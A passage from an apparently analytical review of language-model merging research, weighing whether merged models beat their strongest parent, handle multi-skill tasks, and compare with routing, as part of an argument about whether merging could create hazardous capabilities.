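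In most of these experiments, one organisation trained all the parents. Cohere could retrain a specialist that merged badly, and it spent much of its effort doing so. He and colleagues avoided public specialists because their quality varies, good ones are scarce in some domains, and a shared base model does not guarantee compatibility. They cite earlier work in which merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly damaged performance, although both descend from Llama 2. They also left out specialists for long texts, because training for long texts often changes how a model represents word positions and makes it impossible to merge in the usual way.

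The ResMerge experiments are closer to the case that matters because they merged public models from separate research teams. The high retention in the Qwen groups is evidence that specialists can merge well even if their developers don't coordinate. However, all the parent models within a group shared an architecture and a base model, and the researchers chose groups they knew were compatible.

Merging worked less well in their fourth reinforcement-learning group, built on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama. The three parents had overall averages between 19.60 and 22.21. ResMerge reached 22.34, but plain TIES scored 9.33, and a variant that first drops parameter changes at random scored 0.39, leaving a model that could do almost nothing. The researchers had tuned the competing methods on a Qwen group and then used either those settings or the original defaults, so tuning on the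 Llama group might have prevented the low scores. On the three specialists trained on example answers, ResMerge scored 45.54 overall, behind task arithmetic's 47.89. The best method therefore depends on how the parents were trained, which an outsider may not know.

The benchmarks also limit what these results imply about hazards. They cover school and competition mathematics, programming, translation, tool use and answering questions from documents. Those that cover safety mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how useful its answers would be if it complied. Expert help in a hazardous domain might depend on general reasoning, which merges often keep fairly well, or on rare and detailed knowledge, which may be closer to the hard examples that merging tends to lose. None of these experiments measured how well merging retains that kind of knowledge.

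## Do merged models outperform their strongest parent on hard tasks?

Some papers report merges that beat every parent, while Hitit and colleagues describe earlier merges, Cohere's among them, as keeping much of their parents' skill without surpassing it. Much of the disagreement comes from three comparisons that are easy to confuse:

- the merge's average over many tests, against the average of the best single parent;
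- the merge's score in each domain, against the specialist for that domain;
- the merge's score on tasks that every parent finds hard.

A merged model can win the first comparison through breadth alone, but it needs depth to win the second. Researchers have done the least testing on tasks that are hard for every parent, even though these tasks bear most directly on premise 4, that the combined skills permit a harm no parent could support.

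### Public fine-tunes on general tests

Hitit and colleagues ran a large study of how merging affects average benchmark scores. They took four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and downloaded twelve public fine-tunes of each. Nobody had designed these fine-tunes to be merged. Those of the larger Llama, for example, included a finance model and an Italian-language model. They merged random sets of two to ten fine-tunes, with 15 sets of each size, and then all twelve. They scored every merge on sixteen standard benchmarks.

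In tests of six merging methods, only task arithmetic consistently beat the best fine-tune. The table gives its results, in percentage points, with all twelve fine-tunes merged.

| Base model | Base model's average | Listed best fine-tune | Merge minus best fine-tune | Merge minus base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.82 | +0.89 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.3 | 54.5 | +1.72 | +0.88 |
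| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 59.0 | −0.58 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8 | 58.1 | +1.49 | +0.74 |

The paper gives the merges' average margin over the best fine-tune as 1.13 points, but the four margins in the table average only 0.86. Even 0.86 is too high, because the fine-tunes listed as best for the two Qwen models score below their base models, yet the paper also counts three fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen and four of the larger one that beat the base model. The merges therefore lead the real best fine-tunes of the smaller and larger Qwen by less than 0.88 and 0.74 points, respectively. With those corrections, the average margin across the four models is less than half a point.

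The larger Llama is the exception and probably the most informative case. Its best fine-tune was two points better than the base model. Two of the 15 two-model merges beat that fine-tune, but no merge of four or more models did. Merging seems to outperform the strongest parent when no parent is much better than the base model, which is not the case with strong specialists.

The way Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic also helps explain the small gains. Their software divided the summed task vectors by the number of models, so the method was effectively a plain average. The task vectors were nearly at right angles, and averaging them left the merged model close to its base. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they increased λ. With all twelve models merged, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, two methods that move the model further from its base, scored 2.36 and 5.36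 points below the base models.

The sixteen benchmarks range from everyday common sense to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In an appendix that breaks down the results by benchmark, Hitit and colleagues report that task arithmetic held or improved its accuracy across a wide range of tests as they merged more models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C got worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as medical exam questions. The largest single gain, 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, came from Iso-C on the smaller Llama, even though Iso-C lowered the overall average there. Nothing in the breakdown suggests that merging gave a large, general improvement on the hardest tests.

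In another appendix, the researchers came closer to merging real specialists. They merged three mathematics models with three medical models and found that the six-model merge did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models. But they compared merges with each other, so the result doesn't show that the combined model matched the best mathematics or medical specialist.

### Easy and hard tasks under the same conditions

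Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, varied task difficulty directly. The paper applies population genetics to AI models that inherit from one another and treats merging as a counterpart of sexual reproduction. In its language-model experiments, Gilestro trained one LoRA specialist on each of three families of computer-generated tasks (list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic), then merged the three specialists. A program marked every answer right or wrong.

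| Tasks | Base model | Training runs | Best single specialist | Weight merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Easy | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 5 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Easy | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The merge beat every parent on the easy tasks at all three model sizes. On the hard tasks, plain averaging only matched the best specialist. It did worse with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.17 and falling below the best specialist in every run.

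These scores are averages over all three families, so the merge's wins on easy tasks reflect breadth across families. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the weakest family rose from 0.13 for the best specialist to 0.32 for the merge. On the hard tasks at 7 billion parameters, the merge also scored higher on the weakest family, even though its overall score was no higher than the best specialist's.

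Gilestro also tested routing, which sends each question to the specialist trained for it. Routing scored 0.50 on the hard tasks at 7 billion parameters, ahead of averaging in every run, and 0.33 at 1.7 billion. Because every question went to the right specialist, 0.50 is also what the three specialists scored on their own families. Plain averaging kept about 82% of that performance. Routing's advantage over the best single specialist came from breadth too, since it cannot do better in any family than that family's specialist.

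Gilestro uses headroom to explain when routing beats averaging. Headroom is the specialists' joint score, with every question sent to the right one, minus the averaged model's score. At 7 billion parameters, the averaged model already scored 1.00 on two of the three easy families. The base model could handle those tasks, so diluting the specialists' changes did no harm and routing had no advantage. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, routing did better even on easy tasks. Headroom is large when the base model is weak or the tasks are hard, so neither model size nor task difficulty alone predicts it.

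This explanation is partly circular, because if the router never makes a mistake, its lead over averaging is the headroom by definition. The observation about weak bases and hard tasks is the useful part, and someone could check it before merging by testing the base model. Gilestro notes that nobody has tested whether the gain grows in proportion to the headroom.

The evidence is also thin because there were only three training runs. All the runs used the same test questions, so the spread between runs does not show how much the results depend on which questions were chosen. Even with five runs on the easy tasks at 0.5 billion parameters, plain averaging's overall lead over the best specialist could be chance (p = 0.09), though the TIES merge's lead was clearer (p = 0.006). The tasks were also short synthetic puzzles, which are very different from expert work.

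Poor mixing weights may also partly explain the tie on hard tasks. Gilestro made many merges with random weights and kept the one that did best on held-out questions. The selected merge beat the preset mixture in every run on the hard tasks. Selecting merges this way requires a reliable method of marking answers, which is easy for puzzles but hard for open-ended work.

### Predicting which merges will fail

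Gilestro then used 39 pairs of specialists to test whether the damage from a merge can be predicted in advance. The experiment measured the merge penalty, which is the accuracy a merged model loses compared with giving each task to the parent trained for it. Some pairs had learned contradictory answers to the same questions, some had trained for longer on unrelated tasks, and some had shared training questions without contradictory answers.

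The share of questions on which the two parents disagreed predicted the penalty moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation). The penalty showed no detectable relation to the distance between the parents' weight changes or to their cosine, which measures how far the two sets of changes point the same way. However, Gilestro tested six predictors, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The results suggest that disagreement helps predict the penalty, but they don't show that it is the best predictor.

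The experiment also showed how other studies could overrate the cosine as a predictor. In an earlier version, which left out the pairs that shared questions without conflict, the cosine appeared to be the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. Adding those pairs cut the correlation to 0.03. The cosine had apparently reflected shared training data, which always came with a conflict in the earlier version.

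Teaching the parents opposite conventions did the most damage. In one test, the questions asked for a sorted list without specifying the order, and one specialist learned to sort ascending while the other learned to sort descending. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 on the sorting function, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. No single model can give both answers to the same question. The result fits Cohere's experience that small differences in style or formatting between specialists could spoil a merge.

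When Gilestro extended training on unrelated tasks from 1 to 12 passes through the data, the merged model's accuracy on the parents' tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95. This seems to contradict Horoi and colleagues, as well as Crisostomi, who found that merging fully trained models gave no gain over merging models trained for a single pass. But Gilestro merged two specialists at a time on tasks with simple rules, while Horoi and colleagues merged seven on natural-language tasks that included many irregular examples.

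### Hard tests against each domain's specialist

Competition mathematics and graduate-level science test depth better than puzzles do. Sun and colleagues report scores on such tests for two groups of three public models trained by reinforcement learning. For each test, the table compares the best parent with the best merge from any method they ran, and with the merge from their own method, ResMerge.

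| Base model | Test | Questions | Best parent | Best merge | ResMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 35.35 | 38.72 | 34.34 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 511 | 16.63 | 16.63 | 16.63 |
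| Qwen3, 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 30 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 23.33 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 36.87 | 34.51 | 33.67 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | LiveCodeBench | 511 | 18.40 | 15.66 | 13.50 |

The best merge beat the strongest parent in only three of the eight comparisons, even though it was picked from several after seeing the scores, which favours merging. Two of the wins were on AIME 2025, by three questions in one group and one in the other. The third was on GPQA-Diamond, by about seven questions. Any of these wins could be luck. No merge beat the best parent on LiveCodeBench, the largest of these tests. The merged model that won on GPQA-Diamond, made with TIES, scored close to zero on all four tests of tool use, although two of its three parents had scored up to about 56 on them.

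On the average across all domains, ResMerge tied with the best parent in the first group (41.08 against 41.05) and lost in the second (47.25 against 49.76). So merging these models produced no clear gain, even by the easier comparison. This may be partly because several parents were reasoning models with overlapping strengths, and in the second group one parent's average was more than six points above any other's.

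Changing the mixing weights does not remove the limit. *ACLArena* (2026), which merged models for tasks such as web search and online shopping, found that giving one parent more weight generally improved that parent's skill but weakened the other skills. Equal weights gave the highest average score, 31.63.

### Specialists adapted before merging

The best evidence that the strongest parent's performance is not a firm ceiling comes from changing the parents before merging them. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Not to Interfere* that ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize weight changes that affect other tasks. A mathematics specialist's weight changes, for example, also alter its answers to coding questions, and these side effects make the merged model worse.

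Their method, Resolving Interference, gives each specialist a short extra round of training with two aims. On questions from its own domain, the specialist should keep predicting what it predicted before. On questions from other domains, it should predict what the base model would have predicted. For specialist i, the training minimises

L_i = L_own + λ L_other,

where L_own measures the drift from the original specialist on its own domain and L_other measures the difference from the base model elsewhere. Here λ sets the balance between the two aims, and the researchers used 1. The training needs example questions but no correct answers, and the language specialists took 500 steps each. The adapted specialists then go through an ordinary merge.

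Ramesh and colleagues applied this to five of MergeBench's specialists, built from instruction-tuned models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows the merging method with the highest average score on each base model. TSV-Merge, which reduces the overlap between the main directions of the task vectors, scored highest on Gemma. AdaMerging, which learns the mixing weights from unlabelled questions, scored highest on Llama.

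| Domain | Gemma specialist | Gemma merge, unadapted | Gemma merge, adapted | Llama specialist | Llama merge, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.1 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
| Coding | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | 82.9 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Safety | 83.1 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 93.7 |
| Multilingual | 57.5 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
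| Average relative to specialists | 100.0 | 103.0 | 104.6 | 100.0 | 102.9 |

The adapted merges averaged 104.6% of the specialists' scores on Gemma and 102.9% on Llama. The Gemma merge beat the specialist in all five domains, although the multilingual difference was only 0.1 points. Comparing a merge with the specialist in each domain is the harder test, and merges made by plain averaging usually score below the specialist.

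The result deserves weight, but it is less dramatic than it looks. Much of the gain comes from safety, without which the averages fall to about 103.2% on Gemma and 100.9% on Llama. With safety included, the new method added only 1.6 points on Gemma, where the unadapted merge had already reached 103.0%. It added more on Llama, where the best unadapted merge had reached 98.4%.

Ramesh and colleagues also used the test questions, without the answers, to adapt the language specialists. In a check on image classifiers, adapting on separate validation images instead of the test images lowered accuracy only slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0%. Accuracy with no adaptation was 85.4%. This is reassuring, but the check didn't cover language models.

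A bigger problem is that the comparison uses the specialist assigned to each domain, which may not be the strongest parent there. A mathematics specialist might be better at coding than the coding specialist. Specialists built from instruction-tuned models may also have gained little from their training, which would make them easier to beat. The same caveat applies to MergeBench's own retention figures. Image-classification specialists are usually far better than their base model, and every merge of them scored below the specialists' average. The best merge of eight larger classifiers came close, at 95.2% against 95.8%, but the best merge of twenty smaller ones reached only 84.3% against 91.3%.

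Models with similar scores can also have different abilities. The adapted Llama merge nearly matched the specialist in instruction following, at 60.1 against 60.8, but it passed only 78.7% of the items the specialist passed. If that percentage is based on the same scoring as the overall scores, the merge must have passed roughly three in ten of the items the specialist failed. Another parent might be able to pass some of these, or the specialist might pass them on a second attempt, so we can't tell from the overall scores alone whether the merge can do anything that none of its parents could.

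### Tasks that every parent fails

In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built ten specialists from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and merged them. They then improved the merged model with a search that tried small random changes to the weights and moved towards those that scored well on 200 validation questions. Finally, they took the test questions that all ten specialists had failed and counted how many the new model solved.

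The merged model solved 13.95% of these questions on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 9.46% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 7.81% on its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues treat these as new capabilities, but all three tests are multiple choice. Random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options and about 10% on those with ten, so the merged model did no better than that.

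The other two results are harder to dismiss, because the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. It solved 6.32% of the failed questions on DROP, which tests reading comprehension and often requires arithmetic, and 2.26% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH figure is at most 19 questions, since the test had 1,000 and the best specialist had solved 14.3%. On DROP, the overall score rose from 30.4 for the best specialist to 37.0, while simple weighted averaging reached 22.6 and TIES 18.8. The search was therefore essential, and it used labelled answers, which makes it closer to further training than to merging alone. Starting the search from the best specialist instead of the merge gave only 29.8, so the merge was a better starting point.

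Individual examples support the same conclusion, but only weakly. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a question about a financial table that two specialist models got wrong. The finance model misread a figure, and the mathematics model reasoned about something irrelevant. Their merge read both figures correctly and did the calculation. The paper gives two illustrative cases, and the other is a failure, so this example shows that such gains happen but not how often.

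*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) gives the clearest account of a limit. The paper studies models that answer questions about another model's internal signals. One parent had learned to classify those signals, and the other had learned to answer questions about the instructions behind them. The test, which neither parent had practised, was to recover a secret word that the examined model had learned to conceal.

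Neither parent scored above 9.5%. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the method and weights, while a single model trained on both parents' tasks scored 23.7%. The best merge beat its strongest parent by about three points, while the jointly trained model beat that parent by more than fourteen.

To find out why, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the parents' task vectors that came closest to the jointly trained model's:

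τ_joint ≈ α τ_1 + β τ_2.

With the best choice of α and β, the weighted sum of the parents accounted for only 37% of the joint vector's squared length on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 30% on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Using separate weights for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The remainder points in directions that no weighted sum of the parents can reach. It scored 0% on its own, but adding progressively more of it to the best weighted sum on Qwen raised accuracy almost steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%.

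The parents' task vectors were nearly at right angles, so interference was not the main obstacle. Reducing interference can preserve what the parents learned, but it cannot add what only joint training would have taught. The experiment tested one unusual skill in small add-on adapters, which is limited evidence for a general rule. If a parent had already had more of the skill, there might have been less left to learn.

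### How far the ceiling holds

Merging complementary specialists often produces a model with a higher overall average than its strongest parent on easy tasks, by five or six points in Gilestro's experiments. But merged models usually don't beat the best specialist in its own field when the specialists are much better than their base model and are merged by plain averaging, task arithmetic or TIES. Adapting the specialists before merging can raise the result a few per cent above them, at least with instruction-tuned models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on moderately difficult tests.

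Measured gains are small on tasks that are hard for every parent, and the larger ones required a search with labelled answers or training on several tasks together. *Darwin Family* (2026), which searches for merges that reason better, reports little or no benefit when the parents make similar errors, have poorly aligned internal representations, or already score close to the best the search can reach.

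The largest gap in this evidence is scale, since every experiment described here used language models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Cohere's 111-billion-parameter merge improved on its best specialist on a few metrics, but Cohere did not report testing it on tasks that all the specialists failed. Larger models keep more of their parents' skill when merged, but that does not show that they can outperform those parents.

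Repeated merging might also get past the ceiling, since small gains could accumulate. Gilestro tried it with three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six generations, with each line learning one new skill per generation. When the lines always merged with one another, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lines that merged only when merging improved their score on held-out questions led early, at 0.68 against 0.60 for lines that never merged. By the sixth generation, both groups were at about 0.79, and a single model trained on all six skills without merging reached 0.80.

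## Can a merged model do work that needs several specialists' skills at once?

Premise 4 requires a merged model to use its parents' skills together, so the evidence has to come from tests of combined work.

The answer depends largely on whether the job can be divided among specialists. In a chain, each step needs only one specialist's skills, and its result feeds the next step. A merged model might complete a chain just by keeping its parent models' skills. In a fused problem, a single step needs two skills together, so the merged model must also be able to combine them.

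### A chain of separable steps

Suppose a job has four steps. Specialist A succeeds 90% of the time on steps 1 and 2 but only 20% of the time on steps 3 and 4, and specialist B is the reverse. A merged model keeps 98% of the better parent's success rate on every step, which gives 88.2%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the job is the product of the four rates:

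P = p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4.

| Who does the job | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 and 4 | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 90% each | 20% each | 3.2% |
| Specialist B | 20% each | 90% each | 3.2% |
| Merged model | 88.2% each | 88.2% each | 60.5% |
| A person switching between A and B | 90% each | 90% each | 65.6% |

The merged model is slightly worse at each step than whichever parent is better at that step, but it completes the whole job almost 19 times as often as either parent because it combines both parents' skills.

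However, someone who has both specialists can use A for the first two steps and B for the last two, and will succeed 65.6% of the time. In this example, merging adds convenience and automation more than capability. The person no longer has to work out which specialist each step needs or copy results from one to the other, though a short program might do the same.

Adding a fifth step that both specialists manage only 2% of the time lowers the merged model's success rate to 1.2%. The person who switches between specialists does hardly better, at 1.3%. Neither approach helps with a step that no parent can do, and merging rarely adds much on tasks that are hard for every parent.

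Small losses also compound over many steps. If a job had 20 steps like the first four, a merged model that kept 98% of the specialist's success rate on each step would finish only 67% as often as the person who switches. If it kept 90%, it would complete the four-step job only 43% of the time.

The steps are unlikely to be exactly independent. Some versions of a job are easier than others, so success on one step often goes with success on the next. The chance of completing the whole job is therefore higher than the product of the steps' success rates, and could be as high as the success rate on the hardest step. At that upper limit, each specialist alone would finish the four-step job 20% of the time and the merged model 88.2%, so merging would raise the rate about fourfold instead of nineteenfold.

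The merged model's advantage also depends on whether the person can tell that a step has failed and try again. With ten independent tries at each step, specialist A alone would complete all four steps about 80% of the time. The merged model would almost always succeed, but its advantage would be far smaller than without retries. Merging therefore helps most with long jobs in which mistakes stay hidden until the end.

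### Long tasks in practice

*Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how merging affects long tasks in robotics. The researchers merged specialists that control a simulated robot using camera images and written instructions. They trained one specialist for each task, and ten of the tasks had several stages.

The specialists succeeded in 80.8% of their attempts at these long tasks. Four methods that merge all the specialists into one fixed set of weights succeeded in only 14.0% to 28.2%, although the merged models had, on average, met more than half of a task's goals at their best point. On 18 shorter tasks, fixed merges averaged 52.8% and the specialists 65.6%. The merges therefore retained about 80% of the specialists' success rate on the short tasks but only 17% to 35% on the long ones. The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, but the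 drop is what we would expect if small errors build up. A slightly wrong movement changes what the robot's cameras show next, which makes the next movement harder to get right.

The researchers' own method, PolicyWeave, succeeded in 75.4% of attempts at the long tasks, a retention of 0.93. At the start of each attempt, it ranks the specialists by how strongly their weight changes respond to the scene and the instruction. It then picks the top one, or merges a few if the ranking is unstable. It nearly always picked just one, using 1.076 specialists on average. In the few attempts where it merged several, it succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% when the researchers made it use only its top choice. Those percentages fit 21 and 12 successes out of 33, so the gain comes from a small sample.

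PolicyWeave shows that a combined system can keep its specialists' skills at long tasks, mostly by choosing the right specialist. It does not test the four-step chain, because every specialist had learned a whole task. Testing the chain would require specialists each trained on only some of the steps.

### Mathematics in another language

The best-known attempt to combine two skills by merging comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) tried to build a model that could solve school mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with three models fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English.

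Evolutionary merging searches for good merge settings automatically. The search tried 1,000 merges that differed in how much each parent model contributed and how many of its weight changes the merge kept. It scored every merge on 1,069 Japanese problems and selected the best. The final test used 250 other problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

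| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese-language parent | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 30.0 |
| TIES merge without the search | 4.4 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved weight merge | 52.0 |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2 |

The evolved weight merge solved 130 of the 250 problems (52%), while the best parent solved 75 (30%). Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 practice problems used for the merge raised the score to 43.2% at most, so access to those problems does not fully explain the gain. Merging two 13-billion-parameter models gave a similar improvement, from 13.2% for the better parent to 31.2%.

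But the parents' scores understate their mathematical ability. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the English version of this test, so language accounts for most of its failures in Japanese. In the experiment with larger models, Akiba and colleagues found that the mathematics parent sometimes reasoned correctly but answered in English, which counted as wrong.

Someone could therefore translate each problem into English, give it to WizardMath and translate the answer back. With accurate translation, this might well beat the merged model's 52.0%. Most of these problems are closer to a chain than to a fused problem. The clearest exceptions are questions that need knowledge of Japanese culture as well as arithmetic, but Akiba and colleagues show only a few.

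*MERGE³* (2025) cut the computation needed for the search about 50-fold by testing each merge on a small sample of questions and estimating the rest. Crisostomi estimates that the search takes about a day on one consumer graphics card. Merging a mathematics model with a Romanian, Dutch, German or Japanese model produced a model that beat both parents by 10 to 20% in that language. Standard merges made without the search often did worse than the parents. As a control, the researchers merged an Italian model with itself and saw no improvement, which suggests that the gains came from combining different skills. Answers again had to be in the target language, so the parents' low scores may reflect their language skills more than their mathematics.

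### Mathematics solved by writing code

*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied a task that seems closer to needing several skills at once. The model reads a word problem with awkwardly large numbers and must write a short program that computes the answer. The researchers trained two LoRA adapters (small add-ons to a model), one on mathematics and one on code. They then used a small sample of the adapters' training data to learn how much weight to give each adapter in every layer.

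On 1,319 problems, the base model scored 5.91%, the code adapter 8.04%, the mathematics adapter 14.18% and the merged model 21.11%. The merged model also beat a single adapter trained on both kinds of data, which scored 18.8%, even though joint training usually beats merging. Format may explain part of this lead, because the merged models wrote a program more than 99% of the time, while the jointly trained model did not always write one.

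Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merge must have solved some problems that neither adapter could solve alone. If each adapter still solves everything the base model solved, their successes overlap by at least 5.91%. Between them, they then solve at most

14.18 + 8.04 − 5.91 = 16.31%.

The merge solved 21.11% of the problems. If the assumption about overlap holds, about 4.8% of the problems, or roughly 63, were solved by the merge but by neither adapter. But the assumption may not hold, because fine-tuning can also make a model fail problems it used to solve. Without it, the two adapters could have solved up to 22.22% between them, and the merge may have solved nothing new. Comparing the lists of solved problems would settle this.

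Even if the merged model did solve new problems, those problems may not require both skills in a single model. The mathematics adapter scored 55% on an ordinary version of the test with smaller numbers, so much of its trouble was with arithmetic. A person could ask it for the method and then ask the code adapter to turn that method into a program.

Merging's advantage over joint training may also hold only when combining two skills. When Prabhakar and colleagues merged adapters for three different prompt formats, every merge did worse than joint training.

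*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolved a group of eight merged models and reported three questions that at least one of them solved. A mathematics specialist, a code specialist and a 72-billion-parameter model all failed these questions, as did an instruction-tuned model given eight tries. Three selected examples cannot show how often this happens, or whether the solutions depended on combining the skills of two parent models.

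### Facts split between two specialists

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran a cleaner test of whether combined specialists can connect facts they learned separately. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and the other learned where those spouses lived. The combined adapters then had to answer where a given person's spouse lived. In the main version, the researchers used real names but made up the relationships, so the base models could not have learned the answers beforehand.

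Six base models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 1% and 8.8% of the questions correctly after their adapters were combined. The largest model answered only 5.9% correctly. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not fix the low accuracy.

Someone with both specialists could answer these chained questions by asking one for the spouse's name and the other for that spouse's home, but the combined models failed. The four-step calculation assumed that a merged model applies the right skill at each step, and this experiment shows that the assumption can be badly wrong.

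Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a proof for a simplified, one-layer model. Each adapter changes the model's response to one kind of prompt, such as "the spouse of X". A question that mentions both relations partly resembles both kinds of prompt, so both adapters act at once. The output mixes their answers, but the question requires one adapter's answer to become the other's input. Real models have many layers, which could in principle pass one adapter's answer to the other, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

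The researchers then added practice examples to the adapters' training. These used invented people and places, so they did not reveal any of the tested facts.

| Practice examples added | Accuracy across six base models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0–8.8 |
| Two-step questions with worked reasoning, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1 |
| The same questions without the reasoning, in both adapters | 1.0–11.8 |
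| Worked reasoning, in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7 |
| Worked reasoning, in the residence adapter only | 10.8–35.3 |
| Worked reasoning that paired each original relation with a different one | 43.1–92.2 |

Combined specialists can therefore connect separate facts if both have practised that kind of reasoning. The practice doesn't have to cover exactly the same pair of relations, so the adapters seem to learn a fairly general way of linking two facts. Specialists from unconnected developers would both have had suitable practice only by luck.

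The failure may be specific to small adapters that store new facts. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning did link two facts after full fine-tuning. But they also saw problems with mathematics. They trained adapters on two easier versions of a set of word problems and tested the combination on a harder version with an extra condition. Averaging the adapters cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 68% to 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which were trained on written explanations, suppressed the base model's tendency to solve problems with code. They also point out that the test in *LoRA Soups* was an easier test of combination, because it mainly changed the size of the numbers and kept the form of the questions the same.

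*Latent Merger* (2026) found a similar limit with a newer method, which trains a network to combine adapters in a compressed form before expanding them into weights. This beat averaging the compressed forms on most tests, but did no better on questions that require linking several facts. The network had trained on reading-comprehension questions that each draw on a single passage, so it may never have needed to learn to link facts.

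### Why specialists may grow incompatible

Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, argue that specialists become harder to combine as their internal signals diverge. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, into a mathematics specialist and a code specialist. They combined the two at different points in training and tested each combination on mathematics problems solved with code. As the specialists trained longer, the combined model's loss fell and then rose, even though each specialist kept improving in its own subject. Over the same period, the specialists' representations of the same text became less similar.

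More flexible ways of combining the specialists helped, but none matched fine-tuning the base model directly on the combined task. The best kept layers from both specialists and trained routers to mix their signals. Its loss was 1.17, compared with 1.04 for direct fine-tuning, so it gave the correct next token about 12% less probability, on a geometric average. Pari and colleagues also tried mixing the original pretraining data into the specialists' training to keep them compatible, but this did not improve the result.

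The link between diverging signals and worse merging is only a correlation, and later work suggests that divergence is not always harmful. *RECALL* (2025) confirms that specialists diverge, mostly in their deeper layers. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler trained specialists with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters for up to five times as long as was best for each one alone. Plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points with the longest training, but TIES merges improved, peaking 2.5 to 8.7 points above their score with normally trained specialists. Horoi and colleagues, however, had found that TIES got worse with long training in older models.

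Kozodoi and colleagues' specialists merged well even as they drifted apart, with the loss barrier between them rising throughout. Gilestro likewise blamed failed merges on contradictory conventions, not on drift. But both studies tested skills separately, so Pari and colleagues may still be right about problems that need two skills together.

In the robot experiments, a more specific cause of incompatibility was training changes to the parts of the model that convert physical movements into internal signals and back. Fixed merges averaged only 17.0% on the short tasks when each specialist could adjust these parts during training, but 52.8% when every specialist kept the base model's version. The specialists themselves scored about the same either way, at 64.1% and 65.6%.

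Averaging two specialists can introduce an error even when both produce the same output. Suppose one specialist multiplies a signal by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 0.5 and then by 2. Both leave the signal unchanged, but averaging each stage gives 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the merged model's output is an eighth too large. Keeping one stage the same in all the specialists prevents this error, but the developers have to agree on that stage before training begins.

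Pari and colleagues suggest that specialists should instead exchange text, much as human experts do. A person using two specialists in turn would also pass text between them. The main experiments on Japanese mathematics, mathematics with code and linked facts compared merged models with each parent alone, with other merges or with further training, but not with two specialists used in turn. They therefore don't show how much merging adds for someone who already has both specialists.

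## What changes when specialists are kept whole and a router chooses among them?

Weight merging makes one set of parameters serve every skill, so the specialists' parameter changes weaken and conflict with one another. Routing avoids this because each specialist keeps its own parameters, which helps explain why it did better than averaging on Gilestro's hard puzzles. A routed system needs more memory because it has to store all its specialists, and it may also run more slowly if several of them process the same text.

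### Routing by query and routing by token

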